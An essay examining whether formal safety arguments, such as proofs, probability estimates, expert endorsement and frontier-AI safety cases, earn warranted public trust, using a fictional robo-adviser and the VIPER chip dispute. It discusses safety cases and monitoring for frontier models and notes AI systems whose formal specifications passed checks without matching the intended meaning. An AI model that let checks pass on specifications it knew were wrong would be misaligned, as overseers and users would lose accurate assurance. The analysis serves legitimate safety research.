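# Do formal safety arguments produce warranted public trust in AI systems?

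## Formal safety arguments and the claim that they earn public trust

A formal safety argument is an explicit argument that a system is safe, based on a mathematical proof, a calculated probability, the endorsement of experts, or some combination of these. Engineers have written such arguments about reactors and aircraft for decades, mostly for regulators. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write them too, and some hope the arguments will also give ordinary people good reason to trust the systems they use. Whether that happens depends partly on the engineering and partly on how people respond when they are told about it.

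*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 520 participants in Germany, based on a fictional automated investment adviser called FinBot. In the scenario, a bank customer has inherited €100,000 and must decide how much of it to invest through FinBot. The rest goes into a deposit account, where inflation and charges reduce its value. Before choosing a sum, some participants read a description from the bank's website, which said that the company had mathematically verified FinBot and that "its correct functioning has been formally proven". It also warned that this does not ensure proper standards and processes in FinBot's work.

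The proof that the researchers had in mind covers one property:

For every customer x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x)), and RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)).

Here f(x) stands for what FinBot recommends to customer x. A cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio, and only a customer who accepts risk may get a riskier one. The formula does not cover whether the portfolio makes money, though someone deciding about an inheritance could easily take "correct functioning" to mean that. She also cannot check the proof, because such proofs are, as Tausch and colleagues observe, as opaque to non-experts as the AI system itself.

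Real products come with similar assurances. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advertises a tool for checking the output of language models. It promises "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees" and, in the same sentence, "up to 99% accuracy". A proof has no accuracy rate, so the 99% must describe the whole job of spotting correct answers and the guarantee only some step within it. The guarantee also depends on the buyer's own rules, because the tool checks text against policies that the customer defines, according to AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A bank that wrote a mistaken policy would get answers that match the mistake. In *Prove It, Part 1*, also written for AWS, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) tell start-ups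 that users' trust will decide which of them succeed, and that they should be able to answer questions about error "with mathematical certainty".

### How a safety case combines proof, probability and endorsement

A proof, produced by formal verification, shows that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a written specification for every input covered, whereas testing can only sample those inputs. A probability is a numerical estimate of how often harm will occur. Expert endorsement is the judgement of people with relevant knowledge, either about a whole system or about one step that nobody can measure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes structured expert judgement as a type of evidence for use where empirical evidence is incomplete.

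*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It needs an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for each step of the argument, and a scope that states the conditions under which all of this holds. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds that engineers usually narrow the scope by limiting which parts of the world they are responsible for, specifying the conditions of use, and mostly considering intended use rather than attacks.

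FinBot could have a small safety case. The objective might be that no more than one cautious customer in a thousand loses over a tenth of their money in a year. A proof would establish that every customer recorded as cautious gets a portfolio labelled low-risk. Statisticians would estimate how often portfolios with that label lose a tenth of their value, and financial experts would vouch that the bank's questionnaire correctly identifies cautious customers. The objective follows only if all three claims hold. The evidence for them must also be independent enough to be mutually supporting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling formal, statistical and empirical evidence without asking which assumptions they share. If the statisticians and the experts both relied on the same ten calm years of market data, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

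*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a safety case for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The case rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place.

That claim is too broad to test, so the researchers consider conventional and novel attacks separately. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technically competent non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. No one can measure this directly, so the developer instead runs the model on practice exercises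 called capture-the-flag tasks. The developer can then make a claim that a test score can support, such as that the model did no better than the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability discovery tasks.

Each step down the diagram adds an assumption. Dividing the claim assumes that the list of attacks is complete, and substituting exercises for real attacks assumes that the exercises are representative. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the diagram as "side-claims" and add "defeaters", which are stated reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim. Novel attacks cannot be listed, so the case relies instead on evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the case and respond in time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to this part of the template because it attaches evidence to a claim without arguing why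 the evidence is enough.

The test score is the firmest part of the argument, and it supports the narrowest claim. Much of the reasoning from that score to "no unacceptable cyber risk" rests on judgement, often by experts, so Goemans and colleagues refused to put a number on the top claim. They said it would imply a rigour "currently not within reach". Buhl and colleagues did include a number in an illustrative sketch, where risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. They expected early safety cases to use looser, qualitative objectives. A lay reader who saw such a figure on its own could not tell whether someone had calculated it or set it as a target.

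### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before then, according to Buhl and colleagues, safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without ever assessing its system as a whole. Safety cases required the company to argue that its plant was safe, and a regulator could refuse a licence if the argument failed. Aerospace firms adopted the method, the UK Ministry of Defence came to require a safety case for all the equipment it buys, and makers of self-driving cars followed. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical support for that view, and critics have long said that flawed cases give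 false assurance.

Safety cases were attractive for AI because nobody knew what the rules should be. Frontier models change quickly, even their makers understand them poorly, and most of the relevant knowledge sits inside a few companies. With a safety case, those companies can choose their methods but must explain why the methods suffice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks are company-wide plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a safety case can apply such a plan to one system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made them a research programme.

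The institute's own account, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, was modest. They described a process in which a writer submits a safety case to a "red team" of critics, who send it back or pass it to a decision-maker. They thought safety cases were most useful, for the time being, in companies' internal decisions, and that developers might later publish them in some form. They also conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct one for a frontier system.

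Public trust was among the aims of safety cases from early on. Buhl and colleagues list building trust with users and governments as one of three purposes that a company's safety cases could serve. Goemans and colleagues expected that even imperfect cases could raise the confidence of developers "and, by extension, governments and the public". But the public mostly cannot judge the steps of a case as developers who have read it can, so the claim that developers' confidence extends to the public needs separate evidence.

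The record of safety cases in other industries supports their use for AI less than it seems to. Feakins and colleagues point out that proposals for AI safety cases rely on this record while leaving out much of the practice behind it. An aerospace engineer argues that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of that argument. AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. The track record elsewhere does not apply to AI if the practice that produced it is missing. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety cases also assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people in charge of changes, and autonomous AI strains all three assumptions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett,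 Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood their system, but that time pressure and AI tools that can generate coherent documents have weakened this inference.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documentation from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) links the spread of AI through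 the economy to public trust, and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

Very little of this material reaches users as an argument. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases that business customers could build into their own, although Google DeepMind had published something close enough for the researchers to use in a trial. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that when a laboratory does publish its assessment, outsiders cannot confirm that the assessed system is the one people are using. Lay people usually see an assurance cue instead, which is a sign of safety such as the words "mathematically verified", a percentage or a seal.

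### The hope as an argument

The hope that formal safety arguments earn public trust can be set out as four premises:

1. The argument is good evidence that the system is safe.
2. Seeing the argument, or a cue that stands for it, changes how far people trust the system.
3. Stronger arguments change trust more than weak or irrelevant ones do.
4. The reliance that results fits how well the system performs, and corrects itself when the system fails.

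Trust here is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals when one is uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is conduct, such as how many euros the customer hands to FinBot, and either can occur without the other. The conclusion needs all four premises because warranted trust is trust caused by the system's actual reliability.

Reviewers could read safety cases on the public's behalf, as they do in nuclear licensing, so the public would not need to understand them. This may be the better model, but warranted public trust would still require reviewers to be able to tell strong cases from weak ones, and the public to respond to their verdict rather than just to a seal of approval.

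Researchers can test premise 1 only by examining the arguments and the systems, since users' opinions have no bearing on it. They need to check whether the specification captured what mattered, whether the assumptions held in use, whether systems with approved safety cases caused less harm than those without, and whether reviewers catch planted errors.

Testing Premise 2 calls for an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the argument. Tausch and colleagues ran one with FinBot. Some participants learned nothing about quality checks, others read that TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot, and others read that the company had verified it mathematically. A comparison group got a human adviser. The researchers asked participants about trust and recorded how much of the imaginary inheritance they invested, so they could see whether reported trust and investment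 changed together.

They also predicted that trust would be lowest for the unchecked FinBot and highest for the verified one, so the design partly tests premise 3. The test is only partial because the certificate concerns the company's processes and the proof concerns FinBot's results, so the two notices differ in subject as well as strength. A sharper test would keep a notice's wording and appearance nearly constant and change only how much it establishes, or whether it concerns anything the user cares about.

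Premise 4 is the hardest to test experimentally. Tausch and colleagues asked participants to imagine that five years had passed, told half of them that their investment had grown by 10% a year and the other half that it had shrunk by 3% a year, and then measured trust again. They expected trust to fall most where the assurance had been strongest, because of the gap between what a cue led someone to expect and what the system did, which they call an expectation violation. But a 3% loss doesn't violate the property that was proved. A cautious customer can lose money in a low-risk portfolio that exactly matches her wishes, so a drop in trust might mean that participants sensibly learned something about returns or that they misunderstood what the proof covered. The experiment also assigned gains and losses at random, so FinBot was equally reliable for every participant. Testing whether reliance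 matches performance requires systems that differ in how well they work and people who use them long enough to notice.

Many studies of assurance cues could test only the second premise and still seem encouraging. Suppose two banks each describe their adviser as mathematically verified. At the first, the proof shows that the adviser always respects a customer's attitude to risk. At the second, it shows only that the percentages in each recommended portfolio add up to 100, and the adviser ignores attitudes to risk a third of the time. Customers at both banks each invest €10,000 more when they see the description. A researcher who measured only that increase would find that the description works at both banks, even though customers at the second have been given no good reason to trust the adviser with the extra money.

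## When trust in an AI system is warranted

We can't tell from the extra €10,000 invested at each bank which customers had good reason to invest it, because that depends on how their conduct is connected to the adviser. Describing that connection requires two terms besides trust and reliance. Trustworthiness is how reliably the adviser does what a customer relies on it to do, and perceived trustworthiness is the customer's estimate of that reliability. Any of these four can be high while another is low.

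The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, presumably because they thought the system was working, so its perceived trustworthiness was high when its actual trustworthiness was low. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) treat both as cases of inappropriate reliance, which they think depends partly on trust. People can also distrust a sound system because of their experience with a different one. For instance, a customer who lost money through one bank's software may distrust another bank's sound software.

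Judging a system reliable is different from trusting it. An inspector might examine FinBot and conclude that it nearly always matches portfolios to customers, without having any money invested through it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) holds that trust exists only where a person accepts being vulnerable to what the system does. By that definition, the inspector considers FinBot trustworthy but does not trust it. A customer could agree with every figure in the inspector's report and still be unwilling to let software handle her mother's money.

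Perceived trustworthiness can also differ from reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues cite this result in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper about explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make AI decisions understandable. Trust and reliance can differ too. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A bank customer who distrusts FinBot might use it anyway because her branch has closed.

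Lee and See explain these gaps with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, such as trust. Attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also affect what people do. A notice such as "mathematically verified" acts on beliefs, the first step, so it could change what a customer believes about FinBot without changing where she puts her money.

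Whether "trust" is the right word for an investor's attitude to FinBot matters little here, because Lee and See's definition requires only uncertainty and vulnerability, and the investor faces both whether or not FinBot is capable of betrayal. Some philosophers would object to the word. Annette Baier distinguished trusting a person from relying on an object such as a stool, which cannot betray anyone. Jacovi and colleagues answer that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "trust" correctly describes their attitude.

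### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See graph a person's trust in a system against the system's capability, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse. If FinBot gives suitable advice to 90% of customers, someone who expects suitable advice nine times in ten has calibrated trust.

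They add two standards, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A customer's trust has poor resolution if she rates it at 78 out of 100 for an adviser that is right 60% of the time and 82 for one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments, such as FinBot's handling of risk during a market crash, or to the product as a whole.

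Jacovi and colleagues similarly describe trusting a system as believing that it will keep a particular contract, meaning an explicit or implicit commitment about what it will do. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. In these terms, FinBot's proof covers a contract about risk but not one about growth. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their systems can keep.

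The causal definition of warranted trust is also theirs. Suppose a company with a large budget builds a good model and gives it a polished interface. The two tend to occur together, but someone who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if engineers made the model worse. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a test:

1. Measure how far people trust the system.
2. Change how well it really works, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with a version that is always right.
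3. Measure trust again.

The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues remark that people sometimes describe warranted trust as "calibrated", but trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose two customers, Anna and Ben, both correctly put FinBot's chance of giving suitable advice at 90%. Anna got her figure from an independent monthly count of unsuitable recommendations. Ben got his from an advertisement in which 90% was actually the share of customers who liked the app's colours. Then a faulty update cuts suitable advice to 60%. Anna reads the next monthly count and lowers her estimate to 60%, while Ben stays at 90% because the advertisement has not changed. Both were calibrated before the update, but only Anna's trust was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise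 allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Trust can also respond to performance without matching it. A third customer, Carl, reads the monthly count and adds ten percentage points because he likes gadgets. His trust falls from 100% to 70% after the update, but it is too high both times. The fourth premise, that reliance fits performance and corrects itself after failure, requires Anna's kind of trust. Ben's kind would be good enough only if FinBot never changed.

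The test needs care when a safety notice produces the trust. If researchers secretly handicap FinBot but leave "mathematically verified" on the screen, new customers cannot detect the change, so their trust will stay the same and would look unwarranted. Outside the laboratory, however, a competent verifier might have rejected the handicapped version, and the bank might have removed the notice. A fair test would therefore change FinBot, submit the new version to whatever process awards the notice, and show customers the outcome. This tests every step between the system and the customer, and may show that the verifier is at fault.

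Sometimes people should trust an AI system less. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues against raising trust in every system and says people should keep some distrust of those that do not deserve trust. If safety arguments were good evidence that a system deserves trust, customers would be wary of a bad adviser, if only because the adviser had no such argument.

### Trusting a proof one cannot follow

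Most customers could not read a formal safety proof, though they could read a count of a system's mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a system reasons and finding that reasoning acceptable, from extrinsic trust, which comes from the system's behaviour or from how others have evaluated it. Lay people often cannot have intrinsic trust in a system that does expert work, even if its workings are simple, but they can have extrinsic trust by proxy, through experts who have examined the system for them.

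Philosophers have long debated whether it is rational to believe something on an expert's word. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that if an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a lay person has good reasons to think that the expert does, then the lay person's belief is rational, even if she could not do or assess the research herself and might not understand it. One of his examples was a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 working years between them collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If knowing a result required personally having the evidence for it, none of the 99 would have known the result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously" or only the group knows them, and he left readers to choose.

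Formal verification divides labour in a similar way. One engineer may write the specification, another may run the software that checks the proof, and neither may have examined how that software works. If depending on others made trust unwarranted, the trust of many of the experts would be unwarranted too.

Hardwig went further and said that a lay person who insists on thinking for herself will usually end up with worse beliefs, so she should defer to experts. He made an exception where she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for lay people than for other experts, who can check the argument itself and detect a colleague's bias. This exception matters for AI because the experts who vouch for a system often work for the company that sells it, as in FinBot's case.

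A listener who cannot judge a claim can often judge the person making it. Goldman (2001) makes this point in *Experts* in reply to the usual objection that this kind of trust is blind. Hardwig himself called it blind in a later paper, which Goldman thought conceded too much because it seems to imply that a lay person can never be rationally justified in trusting an expert. You have more reason to accept a sophisticated mathematical proposition from someone you recognise as a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old. Similarly, if you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold.

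Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, requires less of the listener. On his account, she can gain knowledge from a trustworthy source without evidence that it is trustworthy, provided her trust is discriminating and she would respond to strong signs of error or dishonesty. Someone who would have believed anybody does not gain knowledge by happening to meet an honest expert. A licensing system that keeps incompetent verifiers out of business could do the discriminating for the listener, even if she has never heard of it. Kappel's account assumes that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can cite evidence. He admits that this theory has well-known problems and does not defend it. Readers who reject it can use Goldman's reply, but then customers must learn something about who did the verifying, and many will not.

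Someone who believes an excellent source can still be right only by luck. *In the Margins* (Longworth, 2015) uses a note that Pierre de Fermat wrote in a book around 1637 as its example of mathematical testimony. Fermat stated his theorem and said that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too small to hold. The theorem is true, but Andrew Wiles proved it only in the 1990s, with methods unknown in Fermat's time, and mathematicians generally doubt that Fermat had a valid proof. Someone who believed the theorem in 1700 on Fermat's word was right, but Fermat would probably have written the same note if the theorem had been false. Customers are in a similar position when a company announces a proof that no outsider has seen.

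A person can have warranted trust in a proof she cannot follow, as long as something would have stopped the announcement if the proof had failed. Jacovi and colleagues might not accept this where the customer simply trusts the company, because they class that as trust between people and say their idea of warrant does not apply to it. But if an honest bank would withdraw the notice after a failed proof, and customers would then trust FinBot less, their trust does depend on FinBot's trustworthiness, through the bank.

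The customer may also not know what the experts have proved. Hardwig asked whether he could know on a physicist's authority that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that meant. Misunderstanding the claim would not have harmed him, but FinBot's customer could risk her inheritance by relying on a property that nobody has proved.

### How much a certificate should change trust

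Trust can also be warranted to different degrees, because verifiers make mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 investment advisers are safe. A lax scheme certifies 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones, while a strict scheme certifies 70% of the safe ones and 7% of the unsafe ones.

| | Lax certificate | Strict certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advisers with the certificate | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
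| Unsafe advisers with the certificate | 12 of 20 | 1.4 of 20, on average |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 | 70 ÷ 7 = 10 |
| Chance that a certified adviser is safe | 72 ÷ 84 = 86% | 56 ÷ 57.4 = 98% |
| Chance that an uncertified adviser is safe | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% | 24 ÷ 42.6 = 56% |

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which safe advisers receive the certificate divided by the rate at which unsafe ones do. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The odds that an adviser is safe start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The lax certificate raises them to 6 to 1 (86%), and the strict one raises them to 40 to 1 (98%). A certificate that safe and unsafe advisers received equally often would have a ratio of 1 and should leave customers' confidence at 80%.

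Suppose now that either certificate raises customers' confidence from 80% to 90%. That is too high for the lax certificate and too low for the strict one, and any other single figure would also be wrong for at least one of them. If each scheme covered 100 such advisers, about 91% of all the certified ones would be safe. Customers who could not tell the certificates apart would therefore be close to calibrated on average, but their trust would have poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms. Companies would also have an incentive to apply for the lax certificate, because it would earn them the same trust and the strict scheme turns away 30% of safe advisers.

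Hardwig would resist calling the certificate evidence, because he argued that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a lay person discovers that an expert has evidence for it. This is true of the total evidence in the world, but the customer started without the expert's share, so she is right to move from 80% to 98% when she sees the strict certificate. His point does explain why a repeated verdict should not make her more confident. After one lax certificate, the odds are 6 to 1. A lax certificate from a second company raises them to 9 to 1 if that company inspected the adviser independently, but leaves them unchanged if it copied the first company's verdict.

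The polished interface might also have a likelihood ratio above 1, because companies that can afford good designers can often afford good engineers. But once companies learn that polish wins customers, they can pay for polish without good engineering, and the ratio will fall. A certificate remains good evidence for longer if a company cannot get one without passing the safety test. Jacovi and colleagues ask for a guarantee that a system can pass an evaluation only if it is able to keep the contract. No unsafe adviser would then pass, a standard that even the strict scheme does not meet. The pass rate for unsafe systems is also hard to measure, because someone has to establish which systems were unsafe without relying on the certificate.

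### What questionnaires, stakes and choices can show

Experiments that claim to measure trust in AI can measure different things. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues compare two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which they followed the machine's prediction. Certain explanations increased that share. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a questionnaire, and the explanations made no difference. The results do not conflict, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

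Questionnaires are the natural way to measure an attitude, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that most studies use self-reports. A single question is quick but usually less reliable than several. Many trust questionnaires exist, but according to Scharowski, he and his colleagues were the first to validate one specifically for AI. Even a good questionnaire cannot show that people will act on their answers.

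The amount of money people stake is closer to what matters to the customer and the bank. Some researchers use economic games in which players gain or lose money depending on whom they trust, and Tausch and colleagues recorded how much participants invested through FinBot. But people also invest for reasons other than trust. Someone with little faith in FinBot might still have preferred it to the shrinking deposit account. Participants also weren't really vulnerable, because they were investing an imaginary inheritance.

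Researchers can also count how often people follow advice, though people who agree with a system may have reached the same answer alone. A measure known as weight of advice deals with this by asking for an estimate beforehand:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a customer plans to invest €20,000, FinBot recommends €60,000 and she settles on €50,000, the weight is 30,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.75. This measures how much the advice changed her decision, but she may have changed it because she doubted her own judgement more than she trusted FinBot's.

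The choice between measuring reported trust and measuring behaviour matters because the results often disagree. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to assure users about AI, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) discuss the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which feedback about a system's performance raised reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to calibrate what people do, since reported trust is subjective and hard to measure. Behaviour should probably come first when judging whether a safety notice protects people, because customers lose money through what they do. Without a questionnaire, though, researchers could not tell a customer who uses FinBot because she trusts it from one who uses it because she wants to leave her deposit account, so Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues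 suggest measuring both. Before the faulty update, neither kind of measure would have distinguished Anna from Ben, and researchers would have had to make the adviser worse and see which of them noticed.

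## What a mathematical proof establishes about an AI system

A customer who cannot follow a proof can still have warranted trust in it, but only if the proof is good evidence that the system is safe. That depends on what the engineers proved and what they proved it about. Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task of verification in one line:

E, M ⊨ P

M is the program, or a mathematical model of it, E is the environment it runs in, and P is the property it should have. The symbol ⊨ stands for the logic and software that engineers use to establish that M has P whenever it runs in E. People still have to choose M, E and P, and the customer cares about a different question, which is whether the real product will harm her.

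### Proving one property of FinBot

FinBot was fictional, so suppose its model is a simple formula. The bank uses a questionnaire to give each customer a whole-number score r, from 0 for the most cautious to 10 for the boldest, and to ask how many years h, up to 40, she can wait for the money. FinBot recommends putting 8r + 0.2h per cent of her money into shares and the rest into government bonds.

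Next the engineers write the specification. "Every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio" is too vague to prove, so they count a client as risk-averse if r is 3 or less, and a portfolio as low-risk if shares make up at most 30% of it:

For every r from 0 to 3 and every h from 0 to 40: 8r + 0.2h ≤ 30.

They then look for a proof or a counterexample, meaning a customer for whom the statement is false. A customer who scores 3 and can wait 40 years is a counterexample, because she gets 24 + 8 = 32% in shares. Ordinary testing could have missed her, because the formula fails only for cautious customers who score 3 and can wait more than 30 years. Every test would pass if the bank's test customers were all close to retirement.

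The engineers cut the weight on years from 0.2 to 0.15 and try again. For cautious customers, the formula is now largest at r = 3 and h = 40, where it equals 24 + 6 = 30, so none of them can get more than 30%. This is a complete proof that doesn't require testing individual customers.

Proofs about real software can run to millions of lines. Engineers rely on a proof checker, a small program that rejects a proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models can safely write proofs because the checker will reject any invalid proof, and that the hard part becomes writing the specification. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, lists what people must still trust after a proof, including the logic, the checker and the specification. It adds that a bug in the software that translates statements for the checker could lead to a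 valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Where a valid proof can mislead

FinBot's new formula satisfies its specification, but cautious customers could still be harmed. The 30% in shares might all be in one company. The specification also covers only the day of the recommendation, and even a varied portfolio can change after that. If share prices rise by half while bond prices stay level, a portfolio that began with 30% in shares will have 39%.

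A badly written specification can also make a proof worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which an AI system had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of its formal statements to compile, though only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

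The model may not match the running system either. In another of their examples, researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to model how a particular program keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced a published description of the general method, and this description passed every check but had little to do with the program. Neural networks can have a subtler mismatch. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied image classifiers that verification software had certified as robust, meaning that tiny changes to an image could not change its label. The verification assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Jia and Rinard used the rounding errors to construct images that violated the guarantee.

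A proof applies only to inputs within its stated range. FinBot's proof covers periods of up to 40 years, so it does not cover a 20-year-old who scores 3 and wants her money at 70, who would get 24 + 7.5 = 31.5% in shares. This limit is harmless if the software refuses to advise anyone who enters more than 40 years, but not if it appears only in the proof.

Failures can also come from parts that nobody verified. The file-compression program lean-zip has machine-checked proofs of its core functions, but the programming blog kirancodes.me describes two bugs that affected it. One was in the module that opens archives, which had no proofs. The module read a size from an untrusted file and set aside that much memory without checking the size. The other was in the software that runs every program written in the proof language Lean. The proofs assume that this software is correct. The rest of lean-zip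 did well in testing. The blog jmason.ie (2026) quotes the result of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

### VIPER and the word "proved"

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about proofs about programs long before AI could write such proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to others and use the result, finding mistakes along the way. They thought long, dull proofs about programs deserved less confidence because nobody examines them this way. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, objected that a proof can be about an algorithm, which is abstract, but cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal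 that he had misunderstood their field.

The word "proved" soon had commercial consequences. Researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, with verification in mind from the start. They described it at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the circuit of logic gates. Avra Cohn, who did the proofs at Cambridge, explained in her 1989 paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* how far the proofs went.

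| What a full verification would connect | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| The steps within each instruction, and the instruction's specified effect | Complete, but independent of the chip's arithmetic |
| The chip's main components, and the instruction's specified effect | Final comparison unfinished |
| The circuit of logic gates, and the components | No formal proof, though a designer had checked the circuit by simulation |
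| The physical chip, and the circuit | Beyond the reach of proof |

The complete part of the proof did not show that the arithmetic unit worked correctly. Both descriptions contained the same expression for the unit, so Cohn never had to work out what it did, and the proof would have gone through even if the unit added wrongly. Her unfinished work on the chip's main components did deal with arithmetic, but there she had to assume that nobody reset the chip while it was processing an instruction.

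The work uncovered small errors in the specifications, but the chips didn't seem to have them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. When Cohn turned the designers' diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the error later through an unsystematic inspection.

Promotional material nevertheless advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, and another text said the gate-level design had been proven. Cohn wrote that the second claim could be called false. She warned that people who took such claims to mean the design could not fail might cause a catastrophe. Her guess, which she said was not an expert one, was that this kind of proof contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems.

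Charter Technologies, a company that marketed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over the ministry's statements about the proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about the dispute for *Nature* in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991). He recounts in his later history, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), that Charter went into liquidation before a court could rule on what counted as a proof.

Proof checkers have since weakened De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection, because a checker examines every line of a proof that no colleague would read. People still need to read the specification. Fetzer was right about physical machines, but his point applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge. VIPER's buyers had a simpler problem, because the advertising described a proof that nobody had completed.

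A 2026 dispute concerned a similar gap. The company behind a formally verified cryptographic library had attributed a bug to a lower layer of the software. Symbolic Software (2026), a harsh critic of the company, called this "technically accurate and practically misleading" because users had received wrong outputs whichever layer was at fault.

### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

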